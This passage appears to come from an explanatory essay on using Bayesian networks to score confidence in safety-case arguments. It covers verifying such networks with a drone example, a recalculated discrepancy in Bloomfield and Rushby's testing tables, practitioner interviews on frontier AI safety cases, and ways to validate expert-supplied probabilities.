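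Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend Bayesian networks where claims depend on each other in complicated ways, but think that people have to build each network by hand. The network by Denney and colleagues follows the structure of the argument, which doesn't show these dependencies. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a faulty specification can lead to both a faulty program and a faulty test oracle, the part of the test system that decides whether an output is correct. The program may then pass its tests because the oracle contains the same mistake.

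### What verification can show about such a network

A network that scores an argument is a small classifier with discrete inputs, so the earlier methods apply to it. The reconstructed network for the drone has six inputs with five levels each, or 15,625 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A sensible property to check would be that a probe with "very low" reliability never leads to "high" confidence. This property fails if each level is represented by its midpoint, because a very low value for the probe and very high values for everything else give (0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.7, which counts as "high". This counterexample is more extreme than the one Graydon and Holloway found by hand. Monotonicity is also worth checking, because better evidence shouldn't lower confidence.

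Recalculating the results can also uncover mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example gives an incorrect program a 33.07% chance of passing its tests, but their printed tables give only about 14%. The discrepancy comes from the probability that an incorrect program passes when the oracle is also bad. The table lists 30%, but 6/7, or about 86%, reproduces the published result exactly. Someone may have entered 30 for a pass and 5 for a failure, which the software then rescaled to add up to 1, though this is only a guess at the cause. The mismatch affects the evidence because the printed tables give a 99.8% probability that a program is correct after passing its tests, not 99.5%.

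A recalculation can't determine whether 30% or 86% is closer to the truth. Bloomfield and Rushby invented the numbers for illustration, and a network with invented numbers can satisfy every property in a specification. So can a network with inaccurate numbers from experts. If the confidence in the drone's software proof should be 0.6 instead of 0.9, every theorem about the network with 0.9 in its tables still holds.

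Practitioners have mixed feelings about such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Only one spoke positively about quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the exact values often matter less than the relationships between them, and that changing the inputs can show where more evidence would help.

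Validating the numbers would take a different kind of study. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people score the same argument similarly, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores. The most direct test would compare the scores of many safety cases with the accidents that followed. But accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential, so researchers would first have to compile a large historical record.
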